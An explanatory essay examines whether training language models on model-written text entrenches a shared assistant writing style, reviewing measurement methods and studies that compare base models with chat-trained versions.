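# Does training language models on model-written text entrench a stock assistant style?

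## What is the argument, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. These assistants share a polished, hedged and heavily structured style that many readers now recognise. Developers train each new model on an enormous collection of text, and since the end of 2022 a growing part of that text has come from earlier models. Some researchers and users argue that new models therefore learn the assistants' style and use it whenever nobody asks for a particular voice, and that the style is then hard to train away. Judging this argument takes some knowledge of how developers build a model.

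### How a model becomes an assistant

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, it learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. *Once a Response, Always a Response* (2026) gives the standard formula. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the predictions for each token in turn:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

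Here P(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. Training adjusts the model to make the sum of −log P over all these predictions as small as possible. The penalty for each prediction, −log P, is about 0.7 if the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. On average the penalty is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, which is why the make-up of that text matters so much to the argument. For example, if 3% of passages that open a certain way continue in assistant-like prose, the best prediction gives that continuation a probability of 3%.

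Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* illustrates this with the prompt "What's the capital of France?" A base model may continue with the same question about Germany, Italy and the UK, because lists of such questions are common in its training text. If the question is instead laid out as a script, with one speaker labelled as a user and the other as an assistant, the same model will write the assistant's line, including the correct answer. It can do this without any training as an assistant because it is still just continuing the text.

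A simple way to find out what a model has seen a lot of is to give it an empty prompt and look at the most likely output. *The Unconditioned Distribution of Current Open LLMs* (2024) applies this test to a range of downloadable models. Mistral's base model began a travel article about Tulsa, Oklahoma. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B produced a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer, which is rare on ordinary web pages. Microsoft's Phi-3, whose training data included a great deal of model-written text, produced a coding question and a tidy ChatGPT-style reply, although Phi-3 had also gone through chat training, which could explain the result. The author warns that the method is fallible. For example, JetMoE opened with ordinary C code even though its developers openly mixed instruction data into the late part of pretraining.

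Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, the forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern. The first step is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. Human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of these for InstructGPT, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). OpenAI then hired 40 contractors to rank rival answers, according to Understanding AI, and used the rankings to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. This second step is preference optimisation, and OpenAI's version is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Post-training aims for a much narrower range of text than the web contains. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes this text as helpful, polished and structured, the sort of answer that raters like.

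*Once a Response, Always a Response* sums up post-training in one schematic objective, which the developer tries to make as small as possible:

L_SFT + α · L_pref + λ · KL(new model ‖ base model)

L_SFT measures how badly the model imitates the example answers, and L_pref measures how badly it satisfies the preferences. The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's predictions have moved from those of the base model. α and λ are weights. When λ is above zero, any departure from the base model's predictions adds to the total loss, which gives some reason to expect pretrained habits to survive. The strength of that reason depends on the size of λ and on how strongly the other two terms change the model, and developers choose both.

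### Three routes for model-written text

The first route is web contamination. People have been posting ChatGPT's output online since its release in November 2022, and developers scrape the web for training text. *The Collapse of GPT*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that some of what they collect inevitably comes from models, and nobody labels it. To get a base model free of such text, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's old davinci-002, because Llama and Mistral may have been trained on some. The paper compares davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", the uncontaminated metal made before atomic testing.

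Developers also deliberately add model-written text, called synthetic data, to pretraining. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* describes one common form. A company runs its current model on problems with checkable answers, keeps the successful answers and reasoning, and mixes them into the training data of later models. The company selects this text for correctness, so whatever writing style the old model had also enters the training data.

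Finally, models write many of the example answers used in post-training. The 13,000 human demonstrations of 2022 have grown to millions of examples, some written by people and some by models. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether a model picked up another model's text from the web or was fine-tuned on its output. In December 2023, The Hindu reported that a user of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, had posted a screenshot in which it declined a request by citing OpenAI's use case policy. Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, said on 9 December that the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had picked some up by accident. Daily Dot printed his statement along with doubts about it. Ars Technica reported a rival explanation, that somebody had fine-tuned Grok on output from OpenAI's models. The reasoning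 was that models seldom repeat stray training text word for word, so a refusal citing OpenAI's policy looked more like the result of specific training. The AI researcher Simon Willison was among those suspicious of xAI's explanation, but the screenshot is consistent with both.

### The argument in five claims

People usually state the argument in one breath. It is really a chain, and each link needs its own test:

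1. Chat assistants from different developers share a register that is much rarer in human writing.
2. Text in that register enters pretraining in bulk.
3. The next base model then treats it as the default, and writes that way when the prompt asks for no particular voice.
4. Post-training cannot fully remove it.
5. The new model's outputs return to the pool from which developers train the model after that.

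The first claim can be true even if all the others are false. If every company hires similar raters who reward similar answers, assistants will sound alike even when each base model was trained only on human prose. A shared style is therefore weak evidence that assistants picked it up from model-written text.

Claim 3 could mean that a base model writes assistant prose when it continues any page, or only when the page looks like a conversation with a chatbot. The second effect requires far less model-written text in the training data. Suppose that models wrote 1% of web pages but 95% of the chatbot replies on the web. A base model that matches those frequencies will write like an assistant 1% of the time on a random page, but nearly always when the page looks like a chatbot conversation. Since developers build assistants using such conversations, model-written text could determine how an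 assistant writes even if it is a small share of the corpus.

Base models appear to pick up assistant behaviour before any chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that base models refused 48 per cent of harmful requests and chat versions refused 90 per cent, while both refused 3 per cent of harmless ones. But refusal is different from style, and filtering unsafe text out of the pretraining data might produce a similar result even if the data contained no model-written text.

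Claim 4 depends heavily on the word "fully". A statistical test may detect a trace too faint for any reader to notice, which would make the claim true but unimportant. The rival view is that post-training is strong enough to override whatever the base model started with. Claim 5 makes the argument about a loop. Without it, the argument would show only that each model inherits something from the text of its day.

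### Mode collapse, model collapse and homogenisation

Mode collapse is the narrowing of one model's outputs to a few typical forms, usually after post-training. For example, a base model asked for a hundred stories about a lighthouse might write about shipwrecks, ghosts and a different keeper each time. After chat training, it might write a hundred stories in which a keeper called Mara finds an old letter. This requires neither model-written training text nor a second generation of models. A competitor's model may collapse to stories about a keeper called Tobias instead, so two collapsed models do not necessarily resemble each other.

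Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the name "model collapse" to the disappearance of the tails of the original distribution, meaning its rare content, when developers train successive models indiscriminately on model output. For example, if one in a thousand recipes in a human-written collection uses quinces, a model trained on the collection might produce slightly fewer quince recipes, a second model trained only on the first one's recipes fewer again, and a fifth none. Later models in the series produce recipes that don't make sense. This can happen even if none of the models is ever made into an assistant, and the fifth may still write thousands of different apple recipes. A second series that starts from the same collection might by chance keep the quinces and lose the okra, so the two series would become less alike.

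Homogenisation is growing likeness between models, or between the people who use them. For example, three companies' assistants might all offer the same twenty varied openings for a wedding speech. They would be alike even though no single assistant lacked variety. This could happen without any model-written text if all three had learned from the same human speeches. Researchers look for homogenisation by comparing different models' answers. KQED, an American public broadcaster, reported on one such project, in which Liwei Jiang and colleagues put the same open-ended questions to more than 70 models.

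The argument about the stock style overlaps with all of these. Mode collapse would make the pool of model-written text more uniform, training on that pool is the mechanism behind model collapse, and we would expect homogenisation if different companies drew on the same pool. But a style could become entrenched even in models that lose no rare knowledge and improve every year, so evidence that model collapse is avoidable doesn't settle whether the style becomes entrenched.

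### Where the idea came from

The argument combines two separate observations from 2022. The first was that models trained to follow instructions can give much less varied replies than base models. In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, dated 8 November 2022, three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the pseudonymous researcher Janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there is no one answer, in nearly the same words, and it often assigned a probability above 99 per cent to a single next token. The base model's replies varied. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its choices fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Janus also tried raising the temperature, the setting that controls how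 random the choice of each token is. Little changed at 1.4, and at 1.9 the text soon became incoherent.

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, Janus first attributed text-davinci-002's mode collapse to RLHF, but later added a correction because the model had not been trained that way. A follow-up post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, explains that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, and reports more collapse in it than in the RLHF models. Some of the highly rated samples were model outputs, so the best-known early case of mode collapse already involved training on model-written answers.

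The other observation was that model output would end up in training data. The earliest traceable version that concerns pretraining and language models' habits is a reader's comment on *Will we run out of ML data*, a forecast the research group Epoch published in late 2022. The commenter expected text from models to fill the web and "reinforce whatever tendencies and oddities they have", perhaps permanently tying later models to the styles and topics of 2010 to 2030. Something similar had already happened in machine translation. As Google Translate improved, people posted its translations of their own websites, and anyone collecting parallel texts to train translation systems then had to work hard to screen them out.

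It is unclear who first had the idea. In 2022, the essayist Gwern's *Model Collapse Won't Happen* was already responding to a similar "repeated criticism" that image generators such as DALL·E 2 pollute the internet. Early in 2023, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang remarked that copies of copies get worse. The researchers who named model collapse credited him on their blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, after noticing that he had made the point before them.

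One reply to the 2022 commenter argued that developers can remove model-written text if a classifier can detect it, and that any text a classifier can't detect must be good enough to keep. The person who wrote the reply later disowned this argument, after another reader objected that bad text can escape every available classifier. Style adds a further difficulty, because each document may be good on its own and the sameness shows only across thousands of them.

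Through 2023 and 2024, users of open models, whose weights anyone can download, complained in forums that model after model had the stock phrases and predictable layout of OpenAI's GPT models. They blamed fine-tuning on GPT answers, which was cheap and did raise quality. They were mostly complaining about this kind of distillation in post-training, though some already expected the same phrases to reach pretraining through the web.

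In *Generative AI mode collapse*, a note on what he calls "ChatGPTese", Gwern argues that so many people and companies use ChatGPT to write, rate and rewrite text that even models without RLHF end up imitating its mode collapse. His *'AI mode collapse' directory* dates the note to 2022, but the note mentions Claude 3, a model from 2024, so he revised it later and this passage may have been written after 2022.

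Gwern also made the best early counter-argument. In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, he argues that if an error is consistent enough for a critic to notice, it is consistent enough for a model to learn as "just another style", which users can request or not. In the later *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, he adds that old outputs can carry useful information, such as people's corrections and choices among drafts, and that the collapse results do not apply to real training, where nobody throws away all the human text. These arguments are persuasive about what a model can write, but they do not settle claim 3, which is about what it writes when the prompt gives no hint of a style.

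Forethought, a research organisation, has since generalised the argument under the name "direct inertia", in which a model's behaviour passes to its successors through synthetic and web data without anyone deciding that it should. The author expects this inertia to be easy to overcome when a habit is easy to notice and well defined, because a developer can write training examples against it, and much harder to overcome for broad attitudes. A favourite word is plainly the easy kind of habit, but whether a whole register is too depends on what it consists of.

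## What marks the stock assistant style, and how is it measured?

The stock assistant style shows in word choice, sentence structure, page layout and attitude towards the subject and reader. Word choice is easier to measure than attitude, so the published measurements cover the style unevenly.

### The style at four levels

The best-known marker is the phrase "delve into". Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features in essays by thirteen models, some of them base models. On average, the models used "delve into" about 37 times as often as a human reference corpus, "navigate" about 10 times as often and "robust" about 7 times. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), which had professional writers edit model-written passages, found less obvious markers. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the models' responses. Phrases such as "sense of" and "weight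 of" were also frequent in the responses, but rare or absent in the human passages.

The sentence-level habit that now draws most complaints is contrast, as in "This isn't a setback, it's an opportunity." A less obvious version uses "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, counted that phrase in papers on natural language processing. It occurred 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.993 times in 2026, and more often still in papers that GPT models wrote from real titles and abstracts. People also complain about contrast on social media, but these complaints are weak evidence. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists several from Chinese platforms, including one whose author made up the examples and one that doesn't identify the exact model. It also includes a post pointing out that people use contrasts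 all the time.

The familiar chat layout uses headers, bullet points, bold type and a closing summary. It is easy to turn off. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve chat models for 1,000-word essays, with and without an instruction to write plain paragraphs. The instruction nearly eliminated headers, bullets and bold type from every model's output, but it did not always remove em dashes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 still used 9.1 per 1,000 words, down from 10.6.

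Stance is the hardest level to measure. An assistant might open with "Certainly!", give the advantages and drawbacks equal space, and end by saying that the answer depends on your circumstances. The "no one answer" reply that Janus kept getting from text-davinci-002 was an early example. But the thirteen models Mahapatra tested used hedging words such as "might", "perhaps" and "maybe" at 83% of the human reference's rate, and none began a sentence with "Certainly" or "Absolutely". I would not conclude from these counts that assistants don't hedge or flatter.

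All the prompts asked for essays, whereas "Certainly!" belongs at the start of a reply to a person. Evenness can also lie in how an argument is arranged, which can't be detected from any single word.

Any single sign is weak evidence that a chatbot wrote a text. Wikipedia's field guide *Signs of AI writing*, which its editors use to find undisclosed chatbot text, warns that some signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*, people sometimes use the same phrases as models because models learned from human text, and the guide recommends looking for several signs together.

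### Counting against a human corpus

The simplest measure is Mahapatra's amplification ratio:

amplification ratio = rate in the model's output ÷ rate in a human reference corpus

If a phrase occurs 2 times per million words in human text and 70 times per million in a model's output, the ratio is 70 ÷ 2 = 35. A ratio of 1 means the model uses the phrase as often as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it uses the phrase less often.

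A phrase can have a high ratio and still be rare. At 70 uses per million words, this one would appear about once in fourteen 1,000-word answers. "Rather than" became only about seven times as common in the language-processing papers, but a 7,000-word paper now uses it about seven times instead of once.

The choice of reference corpus can change the ratio enormously. Mahapatra used two open collections of training text: Dolma for the OLMo models, whose developers trained them on it, and the Pile for the others. These are some of the rates, converted to occurrences per million tokens:

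| Feature | The Pile | Dolma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Markdown headers | 340 | 0.42 |
| Bullet points | 1,120 | 89 |
| Semicolons | 8,760 | 1,400 |
| "In conclusion" | 14 | 4.6 |
| "Delve into" | 0.6 | 4.2 |

A model that wrote "delve into" 21 times per million tokens would have a ratio of 35 against the Pile and 5 against Dolma. The choice of corpus matters even more for headers. Mahapatra's most striking result is a ratio of about 2,100 for headers in a small OLMo chat model, measured against Dolma. Against the Pile, the same output would have a ratio of about 2.6. That model also accounts for nearly all of the average header ratio of 169; the other twelve models average about 8.

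Computer code may explain part of the gap between the two collections. The Pile includes files from GitHub, and the # sign that marks a header in Markdown marks a comment in Python. Many programming languages also end statements with semicolons. Mahapatra found that models use semicolons at 3% of the reference rate, which may be partly because their essays contain no code.

Em dash use varies widely even among people writing the same kind of text. Freeburg measured em dashes in eight published essays and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1's rate is 3.3 times the average and 32 times the lowest rate, but well below the highest. Results also depend on which models are tested. Mahapatra reports that models underuse em dashes, at 18% of the reference rate, while Freeburg finds high rates in models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They probably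 differ because Mahapatra's sample consists mostly of small open models, several of them from Meta's Llama family, whose chat versions produced no em dashes in Freeburg's test.

The prompts have a similar effect. Mahapatra's fifteen prompts all ask for explanatory essays, on topics such as remote work and climate change, but the reference corpora contain every kind of document. People write "in conclusion" more often in essays than in forum posts, so each ratio partly measures the difference between essays and the web. Mahapatra gives this as a main reason for the high ratios. Comparing the model's essays with human essays on the same topics would remove most of the problem.

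Counting also requires a program that recognises the feature accurately. Zamaraeva and colleagues hand-checked a sample of matches for the pattern "X, not Y". In papers from 2019, 35% of the matches were real contrasts, compared with 75% in papers from 2026, so the raw counts would understate how much more common the construction has become.

### Grammar and register

Two texts can feel alike without sharing any phrases. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of repetition by replacing each word with its part-of-speech tag. "A romantic comedy about a corporate executive" becomes article, adjective, noun, preposition, article, adjective, noun. A sequence that recurs often enough across a corpus counts as a template. About 95% of the models' film review summaries contained a common template of six tags,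 compared with 38% of the human texts.

The gap nearly vanished for reviews of medical evidence (88% for models and 83% for people) because people also follow a formula when writing them. Human-written news articles contained a template 98% of the time, more often than the models' summaries of them, because longer texts have more chances to include one. Counting templates per word corrects for this. The method needs a large sample from each source, so it can't be used to judge a single answer, and it doesn't take into account what the words mean.

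Register analysis looks at broader patterns of grammar. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* uses the linguist Douglas Biber's 1988 scheme, which reduces 67 features to six dimensions. For example, past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns tend to occur together, and both raise a text's score for narrative. The researchers gave 16 models the first 500 words of human texts from many genres, asked the chat models to continue in the same style, and compared the results with the real continuations.

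Human authors drift too. The later parts of the English texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the openings. The benchmark therefore divides each model's average shift by the standard error of the differences between the two human parts:

score on a dimension = average of (human continuation − model continuation) ÷ standard error of (second human part − first human part)

Most models moved English texts away from a personal, conversational manner and towards dense information. They also made references more explicit, and this was the dimension they matched least well. They copied narrative style fairly well. Changing the temperature had no systematic effect. The shifts were much larger in Czech, where the best overall score was about 40, only slightly better than the worst scores in English. Because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, a score of 40 does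 not mean forty times the normal human variation, and scores from corpora of different sizes are hard to compare.

The benchmark's main weakness as evidence about defaults is that 500 words of somebody's memoir show the model which voice to use. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model can leave its default mode. One comparison comes closer to measuring the default. The researchers also ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with the long instructions that OpenAI gave ChatGPT, and its style then resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own style under a short instruction.

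### Asking expert readers

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, started from readers' complaints. They asked 19 experts in fields including writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for poor AI-generated content, and sorted the answers into seven codes:

- Information utility: density and relevance
- Information quality: factual accuracy and bias
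- Style quality: structure (repetition and templates), coherence and tone

Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by models. They judged whether each text was slop, then marked the faulty passages.

Depending on the pair, 64% to 80% of the passages the editors marked overlapped, but the editors did not agree on which texts were slop. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. A second statistic, which allows for the editors calling only about a third of the articles slop, gave 0.07 to 0.21. By that statistic, they agreed fairly well about factual errors (0.75) and bias (0.73), but poorly about tone (0.24) and structure (0.15), the two codes closest to the stock assistant style.

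The editors' standards also depended on the purpose of the text. Irrelevance, padding and tone predicted that they would call a news article slop, while factual and structural faults predicted the same verdict for short answers. The best set of automatic features scored 0.68 at predicting their verdicts, where guessing scores 0.5, and GPT-5's verdicts agreed with theirs no better than chance.

Slop and the assistant style often appear together, but they are different things. The essay *On Slop* separates bad thinking, which is much older than language models, from the recognisable register of AI. A well-informed answer can be full of that register, and people can write slop without a model's help. The essay also describes asking a model to choose the best of five rewrites of a paragraph. The model chose one that the essayist considered worse than the original. This is a single anecdote, but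 it is consistent with GPT-5's poor performance as a judge.

Zamaraeva and colleagues found a similar split between readers. Two experienced researchers labelled uses of "rather than" without knowing where each came from. Each found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying and about a tenth of the 2026 ones, but they seldom picked the same ones. About half of the 2026 papers contained at least one use that annoyed a given reader. Readers can therefore agree that a style has become tiresome and still disagree about which uses of it are annoying.

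### Trained detectors and StoryScope

A detector is a program that learns from labelled examples to tell human-written text from model-written text. In *StoryScope*, Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on fiction. They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each, and gave the prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Including the human originals, the dataset contained 61,608 stories of about 5,000 words each.

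A detector trained on these stories scored 99.9% on new ones in macro-F1, which averages performance on the human and the AI stories. Binoculars, a ready-made detector not trained on the collection, scored only 55.9%, compared with about 45% for labeling every story "AI". Detectors can therefore be nearly perfect on text from the models they were trained on and almost useless on other text. A high score is also weak evidence of how strong a style is, because a faint but consistent trace is enough to produce one, and it doesn't show which features the detector used.

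Russell and colleagues wanted to know whether the difference went deeper than wording. They used models to draw up 304 questions about each story and to answer them, then removed the questions about style. The remaining narrative features still separated human from AI stories with a score of 93.2%. Some of the differences look like the assistant's manner carried over into fiction:

| Feature of the story | AI | Human |
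| --- | --- | --- |
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| Emotion appears as bodily sensation | 81% | 38% |
| The text names emotions outright | 8% | 29% |
| The narrator addresses the reader | 7% | 28% |

The comparison is biased by its design. A model wrote the prompts by condensing the finished human stories, so the human writers never worked from them. A short summary is likely to leave out subplots, so a story written from it may be tidier for that reason alone. The human stories also come from published anthologies, which sets a high standard for variety.

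Prompts also affect how alike the models seem. Payam (2026) reanalysed the AI stories in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* and found that two models' stories were about 40% closer in narrative features when both came from the same prompt than when one came from the most similar other prompt. The figure fell to 25% when Payam kept only prompts with a very close match, but this also changed the kinds of prompt in the sample.

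### Why the markers keep changing

The early verbal giveaways became jokes, as *On Slop* notes, and the newer ones are rhythms of speech. Developers respond to complaints. Freeburg reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has acknowledged that the company adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes, and Russell and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 uses far fewer of them. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite research finding that some words associated with ChatGPT later declined in scientific papers while others kept rising, probably because people had learned to edit out the famous ones.

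The style also changes as new models appear. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared texts on health misinformation by models from 2024 and 2026, and found that negative contractions such as "don't" were much more common in the newer texts. Stiff, uncontracted prose is therefore a weaker sign of a model than it was. Corrective phrasing, including "rather than" and "not just", has become a stronger one. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe an industry study, *AI tells*, that compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 by nine recent models on matching topics. GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing at about 12 times the human rate. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect the same rhetorical move to return in another form if developers suppress only the phrase.

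A word list from 2023 would miss most of this. It would also show the style declining as "delve" became less common, even if a new habit had replaced it. Comparing generations of models therefore requires a new list for each one, made using human text of the same kind and on the same topics. Structural features may last longer, because changing them means rewriting the whole text. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini edit clichés and purple prose out of 278 of its own stories, the narrative detector's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%. But all five of their models date from the same period, so it is still a prediction that these features will last over several generations.

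## Does the style come from pretraining or from post-training?

The obvious test is to compare a base model with the assistant built from it. If both write in the stock style, the style probably came from pretraining, but if only the assistant does, post-training added it. Two papers from May 2026 made this comparison and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they gave the models different writing tasks.

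### Continuing a human opening

Anand, Singh and colleagues collected 500 human-written openings for *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*. There were 100 each from college essays, news articles, scientific abstracts, Reddit stories and opinion pieces. Almost all were written before ChatGPT, and each was 75 to 100 tokens long, about the length of a short paragraph.

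The researchers gave a base model the opening, usually under a label such as "The following is a short story", and let the model continue it. They asked the assistant to write the same piece, beginning with the first 50 tokens of the opening. They then cut the opening from both outputs and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one. They also filtered out base outputs that had degenerated into gibberish.

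AI detectors flagged the assistants' texts far more often than the base models'. Pangram, the most accurate of the seven detectors in the study, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero, the second most accurate, the rates were 84.5% and 2.9%. Only Fast-DetectGPT did not show this pattern, and it also flagged more human text by mistake.

Commercial detectors are presumably trained mostly on assistants' output, so they could miss base-model text that still differs from human prose. But the same training makes them useful for detecting the assistant style. If base models had learned to use that style everywhere, such a detector should have flagged far more than 9% of their output.

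The second measure was how much each text overlaps with a collection of text from before 2023, about 600 billion tokens in all. For every word in a text, the researchers found the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word somewhere in the collection. They then averaged the lengths:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) ÷ N

Here N is the number of words in the text and ℓᵢ is the length, in words, of the longest match starting at word i. The average fell from human to base model to assistant in every genre:

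| Genre | Human | Base model | Assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific abstracts | 12.22 | 8.82 | 6.25 |
| News articles | 11.74 | 7.78 | 5.34 |
| College essays | 10.73 | 5.70 | 4.87 |
| Reddit stories | 10.27 | 6.76 | 5.16 |
| Opinion pieces | 6.11 | 5.11 | 4.78 |

The human scores are probably inflated, because the collection includes Reddit posts and essays from the same sites as the human texts. The gap between the base model and the assistant matters more, and it is about two and a half words for abstracts and news but only a third of a word for opinion pieces. Low overlap is also not a fault in itself, since an original human writer would score low too.

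The base models and the assistants received differently worded requests, which could account for some of the difference. To check, Anand and colleagues gave three assistants the same raw text as their base models. The detection rate was still higher for the assistants, by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B. This control is imperfect because assistants write worse when they have to continue raw text, but it is hard to explain a 90-point gap by the wording of the request.

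The researchers also looked inside the models for the difference between base models and assistants. A model's internal state at each token is a long list of numbers, and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change across that list. Part of the difference lay along a single direction. When the researchers suppressed it, most of the assistants wrote more plainly, with fewer headings and rhetorical questions, though sometimes less fluently. Suppressing random directions had little effect.

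OLMo-3 and Tulu-3, two assistants from the Allen Institute for AI, were exceptions and barely changed. Tulu-3 starts from the same base model as Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B assistant, which showed a strong effect. Since the two share their pretraining, the difference between them must come from what each developer did afterwards.

These experiments are good evidence that post-training adds a recognisable style, but much weaker evidence about how a base model writes by default. When a base model is given the opening paragraph of a 2012 news story, the best prediction is more text of the same kind. The model could pass this test and still write like ChatGPT whenever the text looks like a conversation with a chatbot. The 9.2% figure is therefore evidence against the idea that assistant prose has spread to every kind of text, but not against the narrower version of claim 3.

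A human-written opening influences an assistant's style much less than a base model's. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) had models, most of them chat-trained, continue Wikipedia articles from the first 256 words. On most measures, the continuations varied less in sentence structure than the original articles, and the most complex sentences were rarer.

### Answering an essay question

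Mahapatra gave the models no human opening. Base models and assistants alike received requests such as "Write a detailed analysis of the benefits and drawbacks of remote work", and the paper compares their average amplification ratios across its 24 features. Four of the base models had a chat version in the sample:

| Model | Base version | Chat version | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
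| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The numbers do not support Mahapatra's conclusion that chat training doesn't cause the "AI voice" and that fine-tuning therefore can't fix it. The p-value of 0.26 means that if chat training had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear 26% of the time. Chance is therefore a possible explanation, but this doesn't show that the effect is zero. Three of the four averages rose, two of them more than doubling and OLMo-1B's growing thirteenfold.

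Four pairs are too few for a test that only counts rises and falls to reach the usual significance threshold of one in twenty. Even if chat training had no effect, and each pair was equally likely to go up or down, all four would move in the same direction one time in eight.

The spread between features makes the problem worse. For the chat version of OLMo-1B, markdown headers account for more than four fifths of the average. If the p-values come from an ordinary t-test across the 24 features, which would fit the published figures, a large change in one feature alone can't produce a significant result. When one feature changes by an amount D and the others don't change, the average change and its standard error are both D/24. The test statistic is their ratio, so it is always 1, and the p-value is about 0.33 however large D is.

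OLMo-1B's jump isn't good evidence of a huge effect either, because headers hardly occur in Dolma, the corpus used to calculate its ratios. The Mistral pair is mismatched because it compares version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the assistant. The table is best read as leaving the effect of post-training undetermined.

### Are newer base models more like assistants?

One comparison in the same data seems more favorable to the contamination argument. Pythia-410M, trained on a collection assembled in 2020, used the features at about 1.1 times the human rate on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024, the average was about 12 times the human rate before any chat training. It also used "delve into" at 178 times the reference rate, more than any of the assistants in the study. We would expect this pattern if ChatGPT's prose had entered the later model's training data.

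The two models differ in almost everything else. Llama-3.1-8B is about twenty times larger than Pythia and may be better at recognising a request for a formal essay. Mahapatra measured Pythia against the Pile, the collection it had trained on, but had to use the Pile for Llama as well because Meta hasn't released Llama's training data. Measured against Dolma, the same Llama output would have a ratio of only about 25 for "delve into". Newer base models also don't consistently have higher ratios. Llama-3.2-3B is newer than Llama-3.1-8B but has a third of its average ratio, and OLMo-1B, the newest of the five, falls between them.

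A base model's apparent habits can also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, Chooi (2026) ran the same Llama-3.1-8B base model on two standard sets of chatbot questions. Only two of about 244,000 word pairs in its output contained "delve". At the rate in Mahapatra's essays, about two dozen would have.

Mahapatra calls this effect "context shift" and adds that some features then reinforce themselves. Once a model has written "1." and a first point, it is very likely to continue the list with "2."

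When answering the essay questions, one of Mahapatra's models used "landscape" about 19 times as often as the word appears in its training data. The model was trained from scratch on part of the Pile, with no chatbot text. The paper's figures for this model are slightly inconsistent, so the exact ratio may be wrong. Even so, a high ratio in a base model is clearly not enough to show that its training data contained chatbot text.

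The paper's proposed cure acts during pretraining. It rewards a model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens:

total loss = prediction loss − λ × entropy

Entropy measures how spread out the predictions are, and λ sets the size of the reward. Mahapatra recommends λ = 5, which raised the small model's average ratio from 0.63 to 0.78, closer to the human value of 1, and made its phrases more varied. It also raised perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about real text, from 48 to 787. The treated model therefore predicted each token about as well as if it were choosing among 787 equally likely ones.

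Mahapatra argues that perplexity and quality are separate, but the paper reports no readers' judgements of the output, and near-random text would also score well on variety. A much weaker reward (λ = 0.1) brought the average ratio to 0.96 and raised perplexity only to 54, which looks like the better result if the aim is to match human rates.

### How post-training can narrow style by itself

Assistants would probably still sound alike even if no chatbot text had ever reached a pretraining set, because chat training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's output. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models had to pick among options that should all have been equally likely, and they gave the same option more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, one option was over a million times as likely as the alternative. Janus noticed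 the same behaviour in 2022, when text-davinci-002 kept choosing 97 as its random number.

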